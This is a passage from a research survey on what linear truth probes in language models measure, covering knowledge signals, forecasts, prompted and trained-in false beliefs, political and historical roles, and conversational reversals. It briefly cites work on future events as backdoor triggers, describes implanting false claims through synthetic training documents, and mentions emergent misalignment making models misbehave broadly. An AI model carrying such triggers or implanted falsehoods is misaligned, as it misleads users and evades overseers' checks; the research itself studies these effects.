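Another probe might show that the model lacks an answer, even if a truth score can't. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models passages paired with questions, some of which the passages didn't answer. They trained a linear classifier on the activation for the first token of the model's reply, using 800 examples. Its F1 score, which combines how many unanswerable questions it finds with how often it is right when it labels a question unanswerable, was above 75% for every model and dataset. The same classifier trained on the first layer, before the model has combined the words, never reached 50%.

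The classifiers worked less well on datasets they weren't trained on, but still clearly better than the first-layer classifiers. Removing the direction from one model's activations lowered the model's own F1 score at recognising unanswerable questions from 50 to 31, so the model was apparently using that direction. However, the questions were unanswerable because a passage in the prompt lacked the information, and detecting that may be quite different from detecting a gap in what the model learned in training.

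Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of the second kind. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, one direction responded to "LeBron James" and another to the made-up player "Wilson Brown".

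Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions. Adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly less common, and the model sometimes invented facts about people who don't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models. The unknown-name directions were also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, as they should be.

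But a model can recognise a name and still get facts about the person wrong, such as by placing Obama's birth in Chicago. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that predict errors in a chat model's answers, and the best one they found had an AUROC of 0.73. It responds to text such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. It could therefore help identify unsettled claims, but it might detect uncertainty as a topic in the text rather than the model's own lack of information.

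Later results differ on how general such signals are. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) finds a direction for unanswerable questions by subtracting averages, the same method that produces the mean-difference truth probe. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested signals of answerability in Gemma 2 across a range of datasets. Ordinary probes beat sparse-autoencoder features on data similar to the probes' training data, but both were unreliable on other data. A knowledge signal, like a truth score, can therefore fail outside its training data.

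### Two readings instead of one

Suppose we nevertheless had a good knowledge signal, one that is high when the model has information that settles the claim and low when it doesn't. Combining it with the truth score would give four cases.

| | Knowledge signal high | Knowledge signal low |
|---|---|---|
| Truth score high | "Riga is in Latvia" | "Tiztoutine is not in Niger" |
| Truth score low | "Riga is in Estonia" | "Tiztoutine is in Niger" |

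A truth probe might give 0.98 to both statements in the top row. The model has learned where Riga is, but for Tiztoutine it may have only a base rate. The knowledge signal can distinguish these cases even though the truth scores are the same. It could also distinguish a 0.5 for a fair coin from a 0.5 based on no information, if we count knowing the odds as having the relevant information.

When the knowledge signal is low, the truth score could be a reasonable guess or an artifact of the probe's direction. To tell which, the researcher still needs to score the claim's negation and check that the two scores are coherent.

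It is tempting to merge the two readings into one number. Simply adding them produces another linear score, which can correct a shift that affects all unfamiliar statements equally, but can't bring a score of +6 and a score of −6 both closer to zero. Multiplying can:

adjusted score = σ(k·s)

where s is the raw truth score and k is a knowledge signal between 0 and 1. With k = 0.1, raw scores of +6 and −6 become about 0.65 and 0.35 instead of 0.9975 and 0.0025. But this would also pull "Tiztoutine is not in Niger" towards 0.5, when 0.98 is a perfectly reasonable credence. It's better to report both numbers, or to let the knowledge signal decide which calibration curve to use for a claim.

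Luo and colleagues found that a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a verdict depends on the question. They then used probes specialised for each of the two kinds of verdict. This and a related method improved the detection of wrong answers by up to 10% in AUROC.

Current knowledge signals fall short of the ideal one in the table. For "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", the truth score and the known-name signal could both be high even though the claim is false. Forecasts about famous people pose a similar problem, because the names are familiar to the model but the outcome can't be known yet.

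## Future events, and facts supplied after training

A model may know a lot about the people and places in a claim about the future and still have no way to know the outcome. No study appears to have compared a truth probe's scores for such claims with forecasts from the same date or with what later happened, though two lines of research come close.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues reported in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) that probes on a model's activations could distinguish past events from events after its training data with about 90% accuracy. Probes can make this distinction without any information about whether the future events will happen. But if future events lie in a different region of activation space, a truth direction that isn't perpendicular to the shift between the regions will raise or lower all their scores together.

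Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would turn out to be correct. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, had extra training in forecasting. It was given a question and some news articles, reasoned in writing, and gave a short answer with a probability. The researchers measured calibration by grouping forecasts of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe and the stated probabilities ranked correct forecasts above incorrect ones about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76.

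So activations carry information about whether a forecast will succeed. But this probe learned its scale from thousands of resolved forecasts, so its results don't show that a truth probe trained on cities would be calibrated on forecasts. It may also have detected how easy the question was rather than how likely the event was. The model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% when they didn't. Probes that read the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned or answered, already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

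### A test with claims that have since resolved

A direct test would apply a truth probe trained on settled facts to claims that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Prediction markets are a good source of these claims. In a typical market, a "Yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens, so a price of 65 cents implies a probability of 65% (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). The researcher should use the price on the cutoff date, because later prices reflect news that isn't in the model's training data.

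The researcher should also use every question that was open on that date, or a random sample of them, instead of picking events that later made the news. *Believe It or Not* used newsworthy events from after the cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. These tended to be surprising, so false versions in which they never happened looked more plausible to the original model. A probe that read the model's credences perfectly would often be wrong on a set like this.

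Researchers also need the model's own forecast. They can get it with a prompt from *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), which gives the model the event, the closing time and the possible outcomes, and asks for the probability of each outcome. These stated probabilities are an imperfect guide to what the model represents internally. *Not One Belief* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction of a linear accuracy probe was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. If a truth probe disagreed with the stated forecast, researchers would have to compare both with the actual outcomes to see which was better calibrated.

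A model may know about events that happened after its published cutoff date. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model about 20 events that the researchers hoped it didn't know about. They had to drop 12 because the model reported reliable knowledge of them. They then wrote 800 false claims about the other eight and asked the model for a verdict on each claim and the basis for it. For claims about the Paris Olympics and three other events, the model reported no reliable basis 55% to 63% of the time. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, it did so only 17% of the time, because the new claims resembled older conspiracy stories. A model can therefore have evidence about a claim even if it knows nothing about the event.

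Most of the probe's training statements are in the present tense, so the researcher also needs to check that it works on the future tense. The researcher could score future-tense statements with obvious answers, such as "Christmas Day will fall in December in 2030" and the same sentence with "March" in place of "December". If the probe fails on these, its scores for real forecasts mean little.

This invented example shows how the results could distinguish between the readings of the score. A model's training data ends in December, and the claims concern a country's inflation rate the following June. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to inflation above 2%, 0.6 to inflation above 3% and 0.2 to inflation above 4%. The rate turns out to be 3.4%. Each cell gives an illustrative score for the claim, then for its negation.

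| What the score measures | Above 2% | Above 3% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth itself | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Degree of belief | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Evidential support | 0.8 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.6 |
| Plausibility | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| Endorsement, when the model plays someone who expects high inflation | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 |

The first row shows the scores that would be correct once the outcome is known. A probe on a model from December could match them consistently only if information about the outcome had leaked into the training data.

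Scoring a forecast at several thresholds, rather than one, helps to distinguish credence from plausibility. Inflation above 4% is also above 3%, so a credence can't rise with the threshold, but plausibility can, for instance if newspapers write more about 4% inflation than about 3%. Scoring the negations helps to identify evidential support, which can be low for both a claim and its negation. As with disputed claims, the researcher would need to vary the model's role to separate belief from endorsement.

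Calibration requires many events. Suppose the model gives 100 claims a probability of 0.7, and 70 of them come true. If the probe scores them all at 0.7, the average squared error is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If 70% of a set of predictions come true and a probe scores them all at 0.95, its mean squared error is about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by scoring them all at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe that scores them all at 0.7 has the same 70% accuracy as the one that scores them at 0.95, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a good credence from an overconfident guess.

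If the 70 of these 100 claims that came true scored higher on average than the 30 that didn't, the probe's scores would contain information that the model's stated forecast lacks. This would mean either that the outcomes leaked into the training data or that the model represents evidence it doesn't use when it states a probability.

A truth probe's failure on forecasts would be harder to interpret than a success. Forecasting usually means combining several considerations, and truth probes transfer poorly to claims of that kind. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about the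 answer that the first probe did not detect. If a truth probe did badly on forecasts, a researcher would need to train another on resolved forecasts before concluding that the model has no internal credences about the future.

### An open conjecture that now has a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows why "unsettled" and "unknown to the model" are different properties. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

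Until the proof appeared, nobody had settled the hypothesis. It is now settled, but a model whose training data ended in 2025 still hasn't learned the answer. The same sentence produces identical activations in that model before and after the proof, so the probe's score is identical too. The score can reflect at most what the model learned about the claim's status before the cutoff, not whether the claim is settled today.

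Even that status differs from a credence. The model was trained on text stating that nobody has proved the hypothesis and that most mathematicians expect it to be true. Two statements distinguish these facts.

| Statement | Status in 2025 | Status in December 2026 | Reasonable credence for the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Riemann hypothesis is true" | Unsettled | Settled, true | High, perhaps 0.9 |
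| "Someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis" | Settled, false | Settled, true | Near 0, or higher if the prompt gives the current date |

A probe that measured credence would score the first statement high and the second low. A middling score for the first statement might instead reflect the hypothesis's reputation as an open question. Such a score would be useful for flagging unsettled claims, but it would be a poor measure of the model's credence in the hypothesis.

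A high score for the first statement wouldn't show that the probe had detected mathematical truth, since expert opinion pointed the same way. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need conjectures with known answers, including some that experts wrongly expected to be true.

The truth reading also applies differently to conjectures and forecasts, because a conjecture's truth doesn't depend on future events. There was a correct score for the Riemann hypothesis in 2025, even though nobody could verify it. A model could in principle work out the answer from mathematics it already had, although it would be remarkable if it did so while reading one sentence. By contrast, no reasoning in 2025 could have shown with certainty who would win a 2026 election.

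### Putting the missing fact in the prompt

Another way to learn what a score measures is to give the model the missing fact and see how the score changes. Schouten and colleagues did this with descriptions of pictures the model couldn't see. In the prompt, they first told the model that a description, such as "Four children are playing in some water", was correct or incorrect. They then used the probe to score a claim about the picture, such as "The children are wet."

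The table gives average scores in Llama2-7b for two logistic regression probes. One was trained on claims alone, and the other on claims that followed a description supporting or contradicting them.

| Prompt | Probe trained on claims alone | Probe trained with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Supporting description, "correct" | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Supporting description, "incorrect" | 0.71 | 0.81 |
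| Contradicting description, "correct" | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Contradicting description, "incorrect" | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The middling score in the first row doesn't establish that ignorance produces middling scores, because it is an average over many claims, some of which may have scored high and others low. Schouten and colleagues also centred the activations on their average and trained the probes without a constant, which tends to put the average score near 0.5 whatever the model represents.

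Learning that it is incorrect to describe a picture as children playing in water shouldn't make it more likely that the children are wet. Yet the first probe gave supported claims 0.71 when the prompt said "incorrect", slightly more than the 0.67 it gave when the prompt said "correct". Part of the reason may be that the wording of claims in this dataset partly reveals the answers, which Schouten and colleagues think affected the logistic regression probe. The choice between "correct" and "incorrect" made more difference on school science questions, where the model had relevant knowledge of its own. Supported answers there scored 0.78 after "correct" and 0.59 after "incorrect".

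Descriptions of other pictures also moved the scores. An unrelated description had about 1.1 times the effect of the relevant one for the probe trained on claims alone, and 0.72 times the effect for the probe trained with descriptions. Much of what these probes measure must therefore be something other than credence, perhaps just the presence of earlier text.

There is better evidence that the model uses the direction when it draws conclusions. In Llama2-13b, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations for a premise towards "false" without changing the text. Scores then fell by up to about ten percentage points for conclusions that followed from the premise, and rose for conclusions that contradicted it. A belief would produce this result, but so would an assumption that the model adopts for the length of a prompt.

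One could test whether a score measures probability or endorsement by varying the reliability of the source. Suppose the model gives a rate cut a probability of 0.7, and the prompt adds that a forecaster who is right 80% of the time predicts one. By Bayes' rule, the odds should rise from 7:3 to 28:3, a probability of about 0.90. If the forecaster is right only half the time, the probability should stay at 0.7. A score that measured endorsement might jump to the same high value in both cases.

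Existing results suggest that models don't discount weak sources enough. Sarfati and colleagues added one fabricated, misleading article to each of 489 forecasting questions, and in 81% of cases the model adopted its evidence and cited it openly. Across these questions and others where they had removed a real article, their probe moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability 84% of the time. Chat training may add to this problem. In one pair of models, Schouten and colleagues found that the chat version was more likely than the base version to represent earlier assertions as true, at least in its later layers.

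A prompt can change the truth direction without supplying any facts. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions learned with and without the question were almost perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B, though different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present. A control that kept the final token the same gave consistent results.

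The question also made some probes generalise better. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the question, but the average AUROC rose to 0.96 when it was added. Perhaps the question causes the model to compute a common verdict for sums and cities, which the probe can then detect. If so, adding the question gives the probe something closer to the answer the model is about to output, rather than whatever the model happens to represent while reading a bare statement. A forecasting study should therefore use one prompt format for training and testing, because a change in format could otherwise look like a change in belief. Ideally, it should also report results with and without the question.

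Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model treat a claim in the prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, such as news articles and textbook passages. Each document assumed that one claim was true and followed a prompt that stated the claim inside a special tag. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model questions. A response counted as belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model's responses met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

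The original model failed related tasks mostly by reporting where the claim came from, though it often went along with the claim. The trained model also reported the source more often for claims about events after its cutoff than for other claims. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model has no earlier knowledge of these events, so it attributes the claim to the prompt.

A Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. In its output, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared much more often when the original model processed a false claim from the tag than when the trained model did. In the trained model, false claims gave about the same reading as true ones. This suggests that false claims no longer produce a conflict in the trained model, but a lack of conflict isn't the same as a high truth score. A claim about an event absent from the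 model's training data may also produce no conflict, because the model has nothing to compare it with.

### Adding the fact by training

If a model learns a claim from training documents, the researcher can later test it with only the claim in the prompt, so nothing else in the prompt can explain the result. *Believe It or Not* trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented one false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and repeated this for 24 claims of varying plausibility. One of the least plausible was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another claim was that the Assad regime had crushed the uprising of December 2024, which the original model had no information to contradict.

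The researchers then trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements categorising companies, artists, plants and so on. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe scored the false version as true and the correct version as false. This demanding standard excludes the pattern seen with invented cities, where some probes labelled a claim and its negation the same way. Most of the claims they tried to implant met the standard, but the most absurd ones did not.

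Claims supplied by a persuasive system prompt often met the standard too, although the model held on to them less firmly. When the researchers told the model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, it abandoned many prompted claims but few trained ones, and the probe's scores fell more for the prompted claims. So a truth score can be high for a claim that the model will drop when asked to think critically. Such a score fits endorsement better than settled belief. The stability of the trained claims is closer to what people usually mean by belief.

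The researchers next asked whether any linear probe could tell the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They then trained an "adversarial probe" to separate true from false across all 60 topics, training on 59 at a time and testing on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic training data.

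This probe detected most of the implausible falsehoods. It missed all five claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. So the model had learned the false Assad claim in a form that the probe couldn't distinguish from a fact. If the original model knows nothing about an event, the truth score after training seems to depend on what the new documents state, not on whether they are right.

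The probe did catch some falsehoods, but this is weaker evidence that the model disbelieved them. The researchers found that a similar adversarial probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents contained many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected signs of how the model learned those claims.

Plausibility also affected how well the training worked. For most of the behavioural measures, the probability the original model assigned to the false version explained about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's expectations before training may therefore indirectly influence its truth scores afterwards, by determining which claims it accepts.

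These experiments used probes fitted to the edited models, so the direction could have changed along with the models' beliefs. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) avoided this by fitting a direction on the original Qwen3-32B and applying it unchanged to models with further training. It used true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, and their negations.

Researchers wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents from the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI assistants. The sets differed in the main motive they attributed to users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just completing the task. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set, then scored claims about users' motives. In each copy's activations, the account from its own documents lay further towards "true" than the competing accounts.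 This result held when the researchers negated the claims.

Since the four accounts disagree about the main motive, at most one can be right. The sentences and the truth direction were the same for every copy, so only the further training can explain the differences. This is strong evidence that the score follows what a model has learned to accept, even when the new claims are about people and the probe was trained on data about cities.

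Thousands of documents that repeat an account also make that account more probable as text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate acceptance from plausibility. Comparing a claim with its negation rules out a simple preference for familiar topics, since both are about the same topic. It doesn't rule out a preference for likely sentences, because the training probably made the negations less likely. One could check this by measuring the probability that each copy of the model assigns to every claim and testing whether the truth scores still differ between equally probable claims. It would also help to train another copy on the same documents with a notice that they are fiction. The claims would become more familiar and perhaps more probable, but the model would have less reason to accept them.

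## Disputed claims: whose verdict the probe returns

Premises and training documents can change a truth score by supplying evidence or something that resembles it. Disputed claims pose a different problem because the model has usually been trained on plenty of text from both sides. A truth probe's score could match either side's view, and what it should be depends on why people disagree.

Some claims are disputed in public even though the evidence settles them. Many Americans believe that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election, but recounts, audits and court cases found none. Researchers can label this claim false, just as they would a false claim about a city. On other claims, such as the effect of a $15 minimum wage on unemployment, informed people disagree because the evidence is divided. Nobody can label such a claim true or false, and a sensible credence might be 0.5 or 0.7,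 but probably not 0.99.

It is unclear whether moral claims have truth values to label. Moral realists think "Abortion is wrong" is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Expressivists think it mainly expresses an attitude. If expressivists are right, a high score must measure something other than truth, such as approval of the claim.

### One probe, two political roles

Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on uncontroversial statements and then applied them to political ones. They started from important Wikipedia articles and used a language model to screen out controversial subjects. GPT-5-mini then wrote true claims about each article and altered each claim slightly to make it false. For example, it changed the genre of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* from science fiction to romantic comedy. This produced 9,192 statements.

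They trained separate moral probes on 8,000 first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as calling in sick when ill or when well. The model had no system prompt (the opening instruction that can give a chat model a role) during any of this training.

Each task had three probes: an ordinary linear probe, one that used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, and one that used the model's representations of hand-picked words such as "accurate" and "erroneous". The hand-picked words make that last probe less able to learn accidental patterns in the training statements.

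The researchers then froze the probes and applied them to 360 controversial factual statements on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and COVID-19. They also applied them to 300 actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. They expected liberals to endorse half the items in each set and conservatives the other half. They used a one-line system prompt to make Llama 3.1 8B respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican.

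For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no role, 98% in the liberal role and well below 50% in the conservative role. The sparse-autoencoder probe gave 68% with no role and 75% in the liberal role. The medians of both alternative probes also fell well below 50% in the conservative role. Factual claims that conservatives tend to endorse scored higher in the conservative role than in the liberal one, but many were still scored "untrue" in both roles.

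The effect on conservative moral stances was clearer. The three probes' median probabilities of "acceptable" ranged from 3% to 21% in the liberal role and from 67% to 97% in the conservative role. The probes already classified nearly all liberal moral stances as acceptable with no role, so the liberal role could hardly raise their probabilities.

On ordinary statements held out from training, the truth probes were 94% to 99% accurate with no role, and the moral probes were about 99% accurate. Accuracy stayed high in both roles, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97% to 88% in the conservative role. So the roles mainly changed the scores of claims on which liberals and conservatives disagree.

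The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. When given no role, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Even in the conservative role, it rarely denied climate change, which helps explain why some conservative claims kept low scores.

These results are hard to reconcile with the credence reading. An instruction to answer as a conservative contains no evidence about elections or vaccines, so it shouldn't change the probability the model assigns to a claim about them. The endorsement reading predicts the change in scores, though the answer the model was about to give may also have affected them.

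But the roles also changed how the model represented ordinary words, not just how political claims scored. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words along a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis in the model's activations. With no role, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). In the liberal role, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (correlation 0.75). In the conservative role, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (correlation 0.79). Seven other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed similar changes.

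The researchers labelled the political statements by who was likely to endorse them, not by whether they were true, so the set mixes claims that the evidence settles with claims on which it is divided. If most of the liberal claims are correct, as they presumably are on climate change, the median of 86% with no role partly reflects accuracy rather than political slant. The medians also don't show whether the roles moved settled claims less than open ones. Sorting the 12 topics by how settled the evidence is would be an easy way to find out.

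### Moral and fictional truths

The moral probes in that study scored actions for acceptability, so they don't show how a truth probe treats a moral claim. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues came closer to testing this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They built datasets for five types of truth and trained a separate linear probe on each, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Type | Example of a true item |
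|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", said of telling a jury the correct information |

For the ethical items, the user described an action and the assistant's turn contained either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". Either sentence could be correct, depending on the action, so a probe had to combine the action with the verdict rather than just detect bad actions.

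Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. A direction learned from ordinary facts can therefore separate correct moral verdicts from incorrect ones. But the ethical items came from a dataset of commonsense judgements that people generally accept. An expressivist could explain the transfer by saying that the probe detects whether the model endorses the verdict, and a realist by saying that it detects moral truth. Learning how truth probes treat moral disputes would require applying a probe trained on factual claims to claims such as "Abortion is wrong" and their negations, with the model playing several roles.

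The fictional results fit poorly with the view that the score measures truth about the actual world, because no real Frodo carried a ring. They fit the evidential-support reading better, because the model's training data contains a lot of text in which Frodo carries the ring and none about Staakess. The endorsement and plausibility readings would also explain them. Ying and colleagues measured transfer with AUROC, so fictional truths could still score lower as a group than empirical truths, as we would expect if the probe is partly sensitive to whether the events happened.

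The same study complicates earlier findings that truth directions for different subjects are nearly perpendicular. Ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension of the activations equally, including thousands in which they barely vary. Ying and colleagues weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) × √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. This isn't very surprising, because two probes whose scores correlate will rank statements similarly. But it does show that two probes can have directions that look almost perpendicular and still give much the same verdicts.

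Other directions worked for only one type. The researchers trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. New probes trained on a single type were still accurate on that type but close to chance on the rest. A probe trained only on cities probably mixes a general direction with one specific to geography, and the geographical part could add an arbitrary amount to a moral claim's score.

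### Claims that a past era believed

Political controversies have no agreed answers, so it is hard to tell whether a role has moved the score away from what the model otherwise represents as true. Superseded scientific claims avoid this problem. Sturgeon and colleagues sorted claims by whether they are true today and by whether a historical figure would have accepted them. The table shows examples for Charles Darwin from their summary.

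| | Darwin would have endorsed it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The 15 characters were ten real people and five types, such as an Athenian chronicler. Each character had 120 statements per category. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time when given a detailed system prompt.

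The aether claim did not move to the "true" side when the model played Darwin, although it should have if the score measured only endorsement. The role lowered most scores, but it lowered them less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. The difference was 0.86 in raw score and was positive for all 15 characters.

After the model was trained on in-character answers, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43 on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, but only 0.05 of that came from the training. So these claims apparently scored well above ordinary falsehoods before the model played any character, perhaps because a superseded theory sounds more plausible than a random error.

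If the probe tracks endorsement, its score for continental drift should also fall relative to its score for natural selection when the model plays Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind when they prompted models to play characters. However, they measured it at layer 30, and in their own check, a probe trained on plain text ranked ordinary chat-format statements no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, where the probe worked, models trained on in-character answers also showed little sign of the effect.

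A separate probe was 95% accurate at distinguishing falsehoods the character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, which alone proves little given the results of Ying and colleagues. But the truth probe also gave the two groups similar average scores (−1.10 and −0.97), so the two probes seem to measure different things. The model can apparently represent what Darwin would accept without representing it as true.

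The model's behaviour fits this. After the in-character training, a model playing Darwin asserted the aether claim. When told that many experts disagree, it replied in character that the question was beyond Darwin's competence. Across the characters, the model defended 14% of the false claims its characters believed when challenged, compared with 65% of the claims they believed that are true today.

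Stronger training did move the scores. Open Character Training trains a model on a written description of a character's values and on the model's own reflections in that role. It raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed by about 0.12 and lowered the scores of modern truths the character would have rejected. The model then defended 62% of the falsehoods. The largest shifts came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Scores for denials of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators rose by 0.28. The evidence refuted such denials long ago, so a shift towards "true" can't reflect better information.

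### When a conversation changes the verdict

A role need not come from an explicit instruction. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth direction in Gemma 3 27B as a conversation went on. They asked yes/no questions at different points, inserted each possible answer, and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". They summarised the results with a margin:

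margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

Suppose the question is "Can sound travel through a vacuum?" and "No" scores +3 while "Yes" scores −2, a margin of 5. If the conversation lowers both scores by 4, the margin is still 5. It turns negative only if the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, so extra text can't cause a reversal by shifting both scores equally.

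In a simple test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The margin then turned negative for basic science questions. The direction might just have measured which answer suited the context, so the researchers trained a more robust probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt.

They then replayed two written conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other it made increasingly strange claims about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy. The margins for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

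Science settles the chakra claims, but whether a language model has conscious experience is an open philosophical question, so the researchers had to choose which answer to count as factual. The reversal doesn't depend on that choice, because the same answers moved to opposite sides of the direction.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role and that its knowledge didn't fundamentally change. The best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The scores swung back and forth as the model took each part, and it would be strange for a belief to reverse every turn. Science-fiction stories on similar topics had much weaker effects, so a large shift apparently requires the model to take the part of someone who accepts the claim, not just read about it.

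The reversals were strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, weaker in the 12-billion one and barely present in the 4-billion one. The smaller models may show weaker reversals because they follow long conversations less well, but these results give no reason to expect more stable scores from larger models.

### When two sources disagree

A dispute can also appear inside a single prompt. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 true claims that an authoritative source asserted and a weaker source then denied. Each prompt stopped just before the verdict. They used a Jacobian lens rather than a trained probe to estimate how strongly the activations favoured affirming words such as "true" and "confirmed", denying words such as "false" and "myth", and hedging words such as "unclear".

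The researchers measured the probability of each of the three groups separately and didn't force the probabilities to add up to 1, so the method could in principle detect strong support for both sides at once. At first the results seemed striking, with the total probability of refuting words thousands of times higher than in simple factual prompts. Hedging words were very prominent in another set of prompts, where a user stated a false belief.

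Most of this came from the wording of the prompts. When the weaker source confirmed the claim and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, refuting words were still hundreds to thousands of times more probable than in the factual prompts. Ending a sentence in "the claim is" makes words like "false" more probable whether or not the sources agree. True beliefs also produced as much hedging as false ones.

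One result survived the control. Let T be the total probability of supporting words and F that of refuting words. The balance is

B = log₁₀F − log₁₀T

If refuting words have a probability of 2% and supporting words 0.02%, B is 2. B stays the same if the wording makes both groups of words ten times more likely. Depending on the layer, B averaged +0.7 to +1.7 when the sources conflicted and −0.8 to −1.7 when they agreed. The sign of B correctly identified 18 of the 20 conflicts and 17 of the 20 agreements.

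So the model leaned towards "false" rather than representing the conflict as a balanced dispute. It often wrote that a true claim was false, even though the more authoritative source had asserted it. The weaker source always came last, so either its position or the word "denies" could explain the lean. Swapping the order of the sources would help separate these explanations. The study used only 20 items per condition and one small model, so its main value is its warning about wording, which also applies to truth probes.

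### Endorsement or a separate record?

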